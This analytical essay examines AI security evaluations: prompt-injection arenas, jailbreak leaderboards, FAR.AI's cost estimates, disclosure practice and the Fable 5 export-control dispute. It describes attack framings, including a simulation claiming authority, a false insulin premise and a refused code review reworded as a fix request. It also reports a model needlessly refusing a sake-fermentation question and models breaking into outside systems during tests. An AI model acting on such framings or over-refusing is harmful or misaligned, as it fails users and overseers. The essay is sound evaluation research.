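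The judges wrongly accepted some attacks. In the scenario where the agent must not speak French, one participant had it repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another persuaded the sales agent that its insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made a tenfold price seem fair. This should not have counted, because the scenario required the agent to overcharge knowingly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes these cases openly but doesn't estimate how common they were, which checking a sample by hand would have shown. A stricter judge filtered the attacks used in Gray Swan's later benchmark, but the 62,137 count comes from the competition itself.

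In 2026 a program checked every harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply for concealment. The judge didn't see the attacker's injected text, so the text couldn't influence it directly. But each attack ran only once per model, and many successful attacks failed when the organisers later repeated them on the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but the rest may have succeeded the first time by luck. An organiser who wants to know how reliable an attack is should run each winning attack several times before counting it.

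### Duplicates

Once participants find wording that works, they reuse it. The 2026 competition's organisers searched the successful attacks for near-copies and found a group of 63, all from the same person. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation in which the injected text had special authority.

The 8,648 successes therefore represent fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. Labs and the press should treat the group of 63 as one serious problem that affects many products.

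Reuse also makes it harder to interpret Dziemian's observation that the models kept failing at a roughly constant rate, with "no sign of a plateau". A longer competition would find many more weaknesses if people were still discovering new ones after three weeks, but it might find few if they were mostly applying old templates to the remaining scenarios. A count of successes can't distinguish these possibilities, though a running count of distinct techniques would come closer.

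If the organiser removes near-copies from the successes but not from the failures, the headline rate falls artificially. It is probably best to publish the rate with duplicates included and report the number of distinct attacks separately. For the 2026 benchmark, the organisers removed duplicates and then kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which left 2,679 attacks.

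### Transfer between models

The organisers then ran each of the 2,679 attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time, and none that had beaten the Chinese model Qwen3 VL worked on it.

With only 44 attacks, the individual rates are imprecise. A rate of 44%, for example, has a margin of error of about 15 points. But the gap between these rates and the near-zero rates in the other direction is far too large to be due to chance.

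The organisers suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that attacks vary in strength and models vary in resistance. An attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will then usually beat the others, while an attack that beats a weak model may not be strong enough to beat the rest. Participants may also have tried the same text on several models, so some of the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 could have beaten weaker models first. Under either explanation, a lab that learns of an attack on the most resistant model should warn the other labs.

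Transfer tests can also change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst of the 13 models in the competition, but the collected attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The collection contains 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, so it is mostly attacks on weaker models. The competition's own rates better measure how well a model resists people trying to beat that particular model.

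The 2025 competition showed the same general pattern, but Zou overstated what it means for companies. He reported that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model, and concluded that an injection circulating in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". At those rates, a single attack has at most an even chance of working on a different model. A company facing dozens of circulating attacks would have more reason to worry.

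### Which attacks to release

The transfer results help an organiser decide what is safe to publish. Gray Swan released the scenarios and judging system from 2026, along with 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. It withheld the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, which would be the most useful to a criminal.

This is a cautious choice, but outsiders can't check the most important results. The 95 public attacks are among the weakest in the collection, so someone who reruns them will learn little about the best models. AISI and CAISI have the full dataset and can repeat the whole benchmark. Gray Swan gives each lab only the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, so that no lab can train on the complete test.

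*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prompt-injection competition whose attacks anyone can download. Independent researchers can check the data for duplicates and judging errors without asking permission. But any lab can also train on the attacks, and a good score on them is then much weaker evidence of security.

An organiser has little reason to withhold the number of attempts, submissions and successes for each combination of model and scenario. Publishing these counts does not help attackers, and it lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

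Participants should know before they start how the organiser will use their work. Under the 2025 rules, they had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the competition, and Gray Swan promised not to train its own defences on them. Any organiser that also sells a filter should state its policy this clearly.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the 2026 competition every quarter. Its index of posts, *Latest News*, lists no further competition results between March and mid-August 2026. The public has learned the results of later rounds mainly through Anthropic, a participant.

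Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, describes a one-week competition on Gray Swan's platform with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5, 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% against the worst model. Anthropic's models ran without the extra protections in its products, while the other labs' models ran as their customers get them, so the conditions did not favour Anthropic. But Anthropic published these results itself, and a lab whose model had done badly might not have published them.

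The tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is a good test of how far a competition result can be trusted elsewhere. The same system card compares the two models in other settings, again with reasoning on and without extra safeguards:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-week competition | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Coding, automated attacker | 7.03% | 0.31% |
| Browser, attacks by professionals | 31.5% | 0.93% |

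Two models that looked identical in the competition had attack success rates that differed more than thirtyfold in the browser. Some of the difference may come from the age of the attacks, since the automated attacker, for instance, had practised on earlier models, which could favour the newest one. Still, a company that relied on the competition to choose a model for a browser agent would have missed this difference. The choice would have mattered much less if the company also used Anthropic's browser safeguards, which cut both rates to below 0.1%.

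The system card also introduces the benchmark behind the Opus 5 results from July. It consists of 1,130 attacks from a round with 28 scenarios, which must have been later than the round published in March because it included newer models. Anthropic warns that the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the other scores. Both models were targets in that round, so the benchmark may contain attacks that participants wrote to beat them, whereas later models face only attacks written against other models. Readers should check whether a model was a target in the competition before comparing its score with a later model's.

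Readers should also check which version of a model was tested. Schneier quotes a result of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries, but also 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, two other variants of GPT-5.6.

### What an arena shows better than one firm's claim

NeuralTrust didn't report how many of its attempts on GPT-5 failed. An arena counts failures automatically, and its participants have no product to sell. An arena also tests many models on the same scenarios, under the same rules and with the models' names hidden, so it can show whether one model is harder to break than its rivals. A firm that attacks only the newest model can show only that the model is breakable.

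CAISI's analysis of the 2026 competition focuses on comparing the 13 models and doesn't give a success rate for any of them. It stresses that the models differed sharply, that the more capable ones weren't consistently safer, and that attacks which worked on robust models tended to work on less robust ones too. This is a more careful reading of the data than "No model was immune", but it isn't an outside audit, because CAISI helped to design the analysis.

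Comparisons between models may also be getting more useful. The worst model's success rate was about 4 times the best model's in spring 2025, 17 times in the results published in March 2026 and 75 times in the June round. The models and scenarios changed each time, so this isn't a clean trend. But in June a buyer could learn much more from the ranking than from knowing that attackers had broken every model.

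A single firm can still do a better job of attacking a client's finished product, with the client's own instructions, tools and filters in place, and of having an expert check whether a particular dangerous answer is correct. A buyer could use an arena's results to shortlist models, build a system with one of them, then pay a firm to attack that system.

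## How to build or read a leaderboard of model security

An arena's results cover a few weeks of attacks, but a leaderboard is supposed to stay current as labs release new models all year. Its publisher has to choose the attacks, decide how much each counts, combine the results into a score, update the attacks and decide what to keep secret. Even an honest publisher can make any of these choices in a way that favours one model or its own product.

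### From attacks to a rank

A publisher that uses well-known attacks favours labs that have already patched them. CalypsoAI (2025) found on its own leaderboard that Crescendo, a multi-turn attack Microsoft described in early 2024, was working less and less often, while two attacks CalypsoAI had developed still worked well. CalypsoAI suspected that labs were "teaching to the test".

Attacks developed against particular models put those models at a disadvantage in a ranking, as in Gray Swan's benchmark. CalypsoAI's leaderboard had the same problem because its attack programs refined their prompts based on what worked best on various models.

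The weights given to different attacks can decide the order of the models. As a made-up example, suppose a publisher tries 50 simple attacks and 50 elaborate ones on each model. Against model A, 6 simple attacks and 2 elaborate ones succeed. Against model B, 2 simple and 12 elaborate ones do. The unweighted success rates are 8% and 14%, so A ranks as safer. If each simple success counts double, A still ranks as safer, with 14 penalty points to B's 16. If it counts triple, A has 20 points and B has 18, so B ranks as safer. Both weights are defensible, so if a publisher keeps its weights private, readers have to trust its judgement about the order.

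Merging results into one number also loses information. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reports a "resilience gap", which is the drop in a model's rate of safe answers when testers add public jailbreaks. A model that gives safe answers 99% of the time normally and 79% under attack has a gap of 20 points. Another with rates of 70% and 60% has a gap of only 10, yet attacks on it succeed almost twice as often. Readers therefore need the rate under attack as well as the gap. MLCommons also sorts results into five grades, which avoids suggesting that a half-point difference matters.

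A fixed test becomes easier as labs learn it, so publishers have reason to change the attacks. But a model's score can then change even if the model hasn't. Keeping the prompts secret involves the same trade-off as withholding an arena's attacks, but a publisher can safely release the scoring weights, the number of attacks of each type and the judge's error rates. A commercial publisher has a reason to withhold some of this. CalypsoAI, for example, offered users of its testing product more detail on where each model was vulnerable.

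### F5's two scores

The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which F5 took over from CalypsoAI, measures how well a model resists jailbreaks and prompt injection, and higher scores mean greater resistance. F5 argues that attack success rates mislead because they treat all attacks as equal, so CASI accounts for an attack's severity (the damage it could do) and its complexity. It also includes a "defensive breaking point", the easiest route to a successful attack and the least computing power that attack needs.

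F5 is right that a model broken only by elaborate attacks is safer than one broken by a plain request. But F5's explanation of its score gives no weights, formula or margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 90 reflects many trivial failures or a few serious ones. F5 made the same complaint about success rates.

To calculate the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), F5 uses teams of attack programs that probe a system, adapt to its replies and attack in several steps. The score depends on how sophisticated the attacker has to be, how long the system resists and whether its refusals reveal anything useful for the next attempt. This method resembles a determined attacker's behavior more closely than a fixed list of prompts does.

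F5 doesn't seem to rerun this test every month, however. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the archive of past editions, gives Microsoft's small model Phi-4 an ARS of 87.34 in every edition from July 2025 to June 2026. Adaptive attack programs would be unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places twelve times, so F5 most likely carried the old score forward. Because F5 put a new date on the whole table each month, a reader could easily have compared a year-old result with a new one.

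F5 shows only the top ten models on each board, although it tested 55 in July 2026, so it is hard to know why a model is missing. Claude Sonnet 5 led the ARS board in July with 98.26 but was absent in August, when 83.09 was enough for tenth place. Either its score fell by more than 15 points or F5 left it out, and F5 doesn't discuss the absence in its August notes.

A model can also rank high because it lacks ability. CalypsoAI observed that small models often resist complicated jailbreaks because they can't follow them. In August 2026, Phi-4 ranked seventh for ARS and averaged 4.9% on F5's capability measure. Such resistance is real, but most buyers would want to avoid the weakness that causes it.

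The "risk-to-performance ratio" column also has a misleading name. All ten of its values on the August CASI board are weighted averages, with 60% weight on the CASI score and 40% on the capability average. The capability figures also change a good deal over time. Sonnet 5's fell from 53.4% in July to 41.7% in August and 23.2% by late November, presumably because the underlying benchmarks changed. Its combined score dropped from 0.77 to 0.68 over those months, even though its CASI score rose.

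### One model in four editions

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B is a good model to follow from month to month because anyone can download it. A lab can quietly alter a model that it hosts, but it can't alter copies that other people already have. These are its CASI scores in 2026, with those of three hosted models:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
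| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |

In June, F5 Labs described Alibaba's models as "surrendering ten to eighteen points each". In July it saw "strong upward momentum" in models from Alibaba and OpenAI. Yet Qwen's weights should have been the same throughout. If F5 used a hosting company's copy, that company might have added or removed a filter. But the test probably changed, because all four models' scores fell in June and rose in August, and three developers are unlikely to have weakened and then strengthened their models in the same months.

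The change affected some models more than others, so a buyer comparing two models could get a different answer depending on the month. Qwen3.5 was 5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini in May, 5 points behind in June and less than a point ahead in August.

Scores lower on the leaderboard changed much more. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the notes for July, gives xAI's Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. A month later, F5 Labs (2026) gave the same model 70.28 and contrasted it with the new Grok 4.5, which came last with 45.20. F5 Labs was right to compare the two models within one edition, because against Grok 4.3's July score, Grok 4.5 would have looked like an improvement of 29 points. xAI hosts Grok and may have strengthened its safeguards between editions, but that would not explain why GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, also rose that month, from 46.58 to 74.65. The August notes describe sixteen new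 models and a new attack, but no change in scoring that would explain these increases.

CalypsoAI had similar trouble explaining its scores before F5 took over. When the average score fell by about 4% in April 2025, it acknowledged that its improved attacks might be part of the reason. After a further fall of about 6%, it concluded that labs were favouring performance over security. In August 2025 it attributed a "massive 12.5% drop" to its new attack programs. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the models got weaker or the attacks got stronger.

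The archive also contains an error. The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's. F5's notes for May give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a February score of 98.06, which should have put it second, but it doesn't appear in the February table. Somebody probably pasted in the wrong month. A buyer who bases a decision on a ranking should save a copy of it.

A publisher can change its attacks and still keep its scores partly comparable between editions. For one edition, it can run both the old and the new attacks on every model and publish both scores. It can also keep a downloaded model on its own machines, with the same settings, as a control. If the control's score drops by 15 points, readers will know that the test got harder, but they can't correct for this by adding 15 points to every other model's score, because models can lose different amounts. In June 2026, for example, Qwen3.5 lost about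 15 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost fewer than 5.

### FAR.AI and the cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI publishes much more of its method. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. They wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To count as universal, an attack had to work on half of a sample of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least three quarters of the domain's 72 requests.

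The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the attacks the tester chose included 385 and 231. Neither set contained one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences between the models are so large that reasonable changes to the method are unlikely to reverse them.

These results are the basis for FAR.AI's headline costs of $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than about $14,000 for Fable 5 or Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok at $24 for cyber alone.

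The technical report doesn't support the launch post's claim that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The report counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the random attacks worked in only one domain, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $58 is an average, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it had spent on random attacks, which must have been about $3,650, by the 63 jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable, allowing for near-duplicate jailbreaks. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, this estimate is $206 if the attacker screens out weak candidates first and $954 if not.

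One weakness in one model therefore has three prices, the highest about 40 times the lowest. The choice of method changes the order of the domains but not of the models. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by one method, at $24, but by another, at $206, it is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found anything. This is probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close copies of one another.

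FAR.AI calculated the $14,000 differently. If a share p of all the attacks it could have generated would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks work. At that rate, someone trying them at random would need more than 300 attempts on average to find one that works, and FAR.AI priced a search of that length. The same limit applies to every model and domain in which it found no working attack, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

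These amounts cover only the model's usage charges for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building one or replacing banned accounts, so they aren't market prices. An amateur starting from nothing would pay more. An expert would probably pay less, since 77% of the hand-picked attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The $14,000 is a lower limit for one kind of search. Spending it wouldn't necessarily produce a jailbreak of Fable 5, and a better kind of search might succeed for less.

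FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. It left out adaptive ones, which are better tests, because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That estimate describes their security more realistically than "none found".

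The judge's missed successes also make the test for a universal jailbreak stricter. In a sample checked by hand, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that got an answer to every biology request would appear to work on only 67% of them and would fail the test. Strong attacks may produce fuller answers that the judge is less likely to miss, and FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of security than it seems. The sample contained no confirmed successes against a Claude or GPT model, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

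The test conditions differed slightly, although the launch post calls them "identical". FAR.AI first screened Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning and the other two models at high reasoning. It also tested Gemini two weeks earlier, with a shorter limit on its answers. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have hurt Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that did best. They also report that the shorter limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers.

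More seriously for buyers, the leaderboard doesn't test legitimate requests, so it doesn't measure needless refusals. When Gleave himself asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a sensitive biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

FAR.AI turned the same set of attacks into a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets version 1.0 if its safeguards stop these jailbreaks, and any combinations that an attacker could easily discover, from reliably producing useful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that some labs already use and have described publicly, so other labs can't reasonably say that it is impossible to meet. But this means the leading labs in effect decide how high the standard is. A new kind of attack that beat all of their defences wouldn't count against any lab until FAR.AI revised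 the standard.

FAR.AI depends more on donors than on product sales. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters who committed the money in 2025. But FAR.AI also does red-teaming for leading AI companies. The technical report should state whether any of the four ranked labs is a client, but it doesn't.

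### Where rankings agree

The security rankings agree fairly well about large differences. Cisco launched its leaderboard on 23 March 2026, and *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Anthropic dominated it. Anthropic also had seven of the top ten places in F5's CASI ranking that month.

F5 and Cisco also rank individual models similarly. In March, F5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 95.47, GPT-5.2 92.58 and Gemini 3 Pro 64.44. Conley and Chang's multi-turn tests for Cisco ranked the three in the same order, also with Gemini far behind. But F5's scores for Claude and GPT were within three points of each other, whereas Cisco's attacks worked about twice as often on GPT as on Claude.

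FAR.AI's and F5's results also agree at the top and bottom. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and the most for Grok 4.5, and F5 ranked the same two models first and last in August. Their results for other models are harder to compare. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but F5 scored them 89.67 and 78.47 in July. FAR.AI's fixed attacks may be too weak to separate good models, or part of F5's 11-point gap may come from its choice of attacks. F5's score for GPT-5.5 had risen 13 points since June, so the gap is not very reliable.

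Agreement between rankings would be stronger evidence if their attacks came from different sources. FAR.AI drew most of its techniques from public research and forums, and CalypsoAI's programs searched thousands of publications for theirs. A model carefully defended against published techniques would do well on both rankings but could still be vulnerable to new ones.

F5 did find one useful outside check on CASI. A separate group of researchers tried a new storytelling attack on 26 models, and F5 Labs reports that the models that resisted it best also ranked highest on CASI. The attack's average success rate was 47.5% for Anthropic's models and 91% for the Qwen and Llama families. F5 then added the attack to CASI, so it can't serve as an outside check again.

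By late November 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first with 98.00 and Claude Haiku 5.5 second with 94.61. xAI's Grok 4.7, set to high effort, was third with 93.31, three months after Grok 4.5 had come last. That may be a real improvement, but Grok's history in this ranking is a reason for caution. The change also makes FAR.AI's July result for Grok 4.5 a poor guide to Grok 4.7.

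Only 1.5 points separated third place from ninth. F5 had cited Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of stability because its score stayed within 1.98 points from February to May. If an unusually stable model's score varies by that much, the seven models from Grok 4.7 down to Claude Sonnet 5.5 are practically tied.

### What to ask of a ranking

A buyer should be able to get answers to these questions from the publisher before using a ranking to choose a model:

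- When did you test the exact version I would use, and which safeguards were on?
- Did you test jailbreaks, prompt injection or both, and did the attacks adapt to the model's replies?
- Did you develop the attacks against any of the models you rank?
- What are the results for each type of attack, the weights and the margin of error?
- What has changed since the last edition, and how far did the score of an unchanged, downloaded model move?
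- How many legitimate requests did each model refuse?
- Has anyone outside your organisation checked the attacks and the judge?
- Who funds the ranking, what do you sell, and have you worked for any of the labs you rank?

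## When to publish a jailbreak, and whom to tell first

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it at once, publish the result but hold back the method, tell the lab first, tell a government, or never publish it. People often combine these options. A firm might warn the lab on Monday, announce on Wednesday that it had broken the model, and describe the method two months later.

Publishing at once gets the most attention. If the post includes the method, other people can check it, but criminals can also use it before the lab has time to respond. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, together with a $500,000 challenge for researchers who found and reported new risks. Pliny announced on X that he had broken the models. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) suggests that going public probably affected his eligibility for the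 challenge.

Publishers who hold back the method do less harm, but their claims are harder to check. NeuralTrust, for example, removed the operational details from its GPT-5 post. Some publishers also hold back the model's name. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article about the UK AI Security Institute, describes how testers got a recipe for a lethal mixture from an AI system that the newspaper agreed not to name. Readers therefore couldn't tell which product to avoid.

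In coordinated disclosure, a testing firm tells the lab first and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. Telling a government makes sense when people outside the lab, such as power grid operators, need a warning. But a government can also force a product off the market, as the United States did in June 2026.

Some details of a jailbreak should probably never be published. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, allows it to withhold specifics that would help someone produce a chemical or biological weapon, while still telling the public that a model gives such help.

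### Why a launch rewards speed

A new model gets far more attention on its first day than two months later, and testing firms know their rivals are attacking it too. *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that NeuralTrust broke GPT-5 within 24 hours of its release. If the firm had first given OpenAI 60 days, the limit Transluce normally sets, its post would have appeared in early October, leaving the August headlines to Tenable and SPLX.

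It isn't clear whether any of the three firms told OpenAI before publishing. Without access to GPT-5 before its release, they could have given only a few hours' notice. Publishing that quickly probably did little harm in the case of petrol bombs, because the instructions were already widely known. It would be reckless with a working jailbreak for biological weapons. A launch post should include a sentence stating when the firm told the lab and what the lab replied.

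A firm can protect its claim to have found a jailbreak first without releasing the method right away. It can describe the method in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the contents. When the firm later releases the file, anyone can confirm that the firm had it when the hash was published. The hash doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked, so the firm would also need a trusted outsider to test it.

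### Why the custom for software flaws fits badly

In ordinary software security, the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and the finder then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has helped with this process since 1988. It passes reports to affected vendors and publishes advisories once fixes are out. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that the traditional embargo lasted a few months, that vendors could not keep a flaw secret indefinitely, and that the finder could still warn other affected parties during the embargo.

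Telling the developer before publishing works best when a flaw has a definite fix. A programmer can often correct a few lines of code and test that the flaw has gone. A lab can block a reported jailbreak and close variants of it, but it can't show that no other wording will work. Google gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a lab block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

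A lab may never be able to prevent all jailbreaks, but it should still act on a report of one it could block this week. Publishing "after a fix" therefore has to mean publishing after the lab has blocked the reported technique. If the finder had to wait for the lab to solve the general problem, they might never be able to publish.

Jailbreaks also often work on more than one lab's models, so a researcher who publishes once one lab has fixed the flaw could expose other labs' customers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls these flaws "transferable" and proposes a central office that would pass each report to everyone affected. Without such an office, the researcher has to contact them all. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations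 could take a day or more.

Even when several labs learn of a problem at the same time, they may not disclose it together. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes incidents in which models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests by Irregular, a testing firm. These weren't jailbreaks, and OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment that had live internet access. The incidents happened in May 2026 and Irregular told the labs in late July, but the labs disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. The press therefore covered one problem at one supplier as a series of separate breakouts. A common publication date would have avoided this.

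Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in who they put at risk. When a vendor announces a software flaw, its customers can install the fix or switch the software off. The likely victims of a jailbreak are third parties, who can do very little to protect themselves if they learn that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Indirect prompt injection is closer to the software case, because a company can disconnect a vulnerable agent from its mailboxes. Early warning is therefore more useful for injection than for jailbreaks, as long as the warning doesn't include a working attack.

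Jailbreaks of hosted models are in one respect easier to handle than software flaws, because a lab can put a new classifier in front of every user at once, while a software vendor has to wait for customers to install an update. Transluce's 60-day waiting period should therefore be enough for most hosted models. A lab can't fix models that people have already downloaded, however long the tester waits to publish.

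Transluce's policy does not clearly cover this last case. It provides for advance notice of severe flaws, including universal jailbreaks, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific, feasible fix. A universal jailbreak of a downloaded model is severe enough to qualify but has no such fix. In practice, the policy's exception for dangerous information would probably determine how much Transluce published.

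### How a private report took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

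Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, posted on X the same day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the post. Within hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of malicious activity with tools. The team must have started before the public launch. Davies's claim doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because he didn't say the team had a universal jailbreak, but it makes the safeguards look weaker.

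SiliconANGLE initially linked this post to the export controls, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that traced the controls to Amazon. Other coverage supports the Amazon account. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

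Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers. It is not a testing firm, and the report was not a marketing publication. It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Neither Nolan nor Axios reports whether Amazon told Anthropic first.

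At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable users had lost access by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's call. Nolan reports that the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

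The administration blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government had then imposed the controls reluctantly. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's attitude had damaged trust. Fox's sources also said the government had told Anthropic this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

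Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix anything. A source at the company told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm on Friday and given Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. In its view, requiring every lab to withdraw a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

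These accounts of Friday conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic's source described a sudden deadline in the afternoon. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because both accounts come mostly from unnamed people with reputations to protect.

The finding itself is better documented, and the evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Fox reported that the workaround had opened the model's "full cyber abilities", but every weaker model that Anthropic tried could reproduce the report's only exploit demonstration. Nolan also mentions a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak. That would have made the matter more urgent, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had.

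On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the model. Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had already trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so the end of the controls doesn't show that the government had come to agree with Anthropic about the original finding.

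### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's paper and concluded that it didn't describe a jailbreak. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

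Moussouris called this "Defense Oriented Prompting" in a post quoted in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026). She argued that defenders need an AI model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and that no lab could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

Her expertise is hard to dispute, although Anthropic chose to show her the paper and she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it. Her argument about usefulness is strong, but it doesn't fully settle the definition. A script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw, so an attacker might be able to use it too. Fable's safeguards had also blocked the first request, then allowed a reworded request for much the same work.

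Anthropic called the technique a "bypass" and said the output fell within its safety margin, so by its own terms this was a minor jailbreak. That description seems best because the safeguards failed to block something they were supposed to, but the output gave an attacker little that weaker models couldn't provide.

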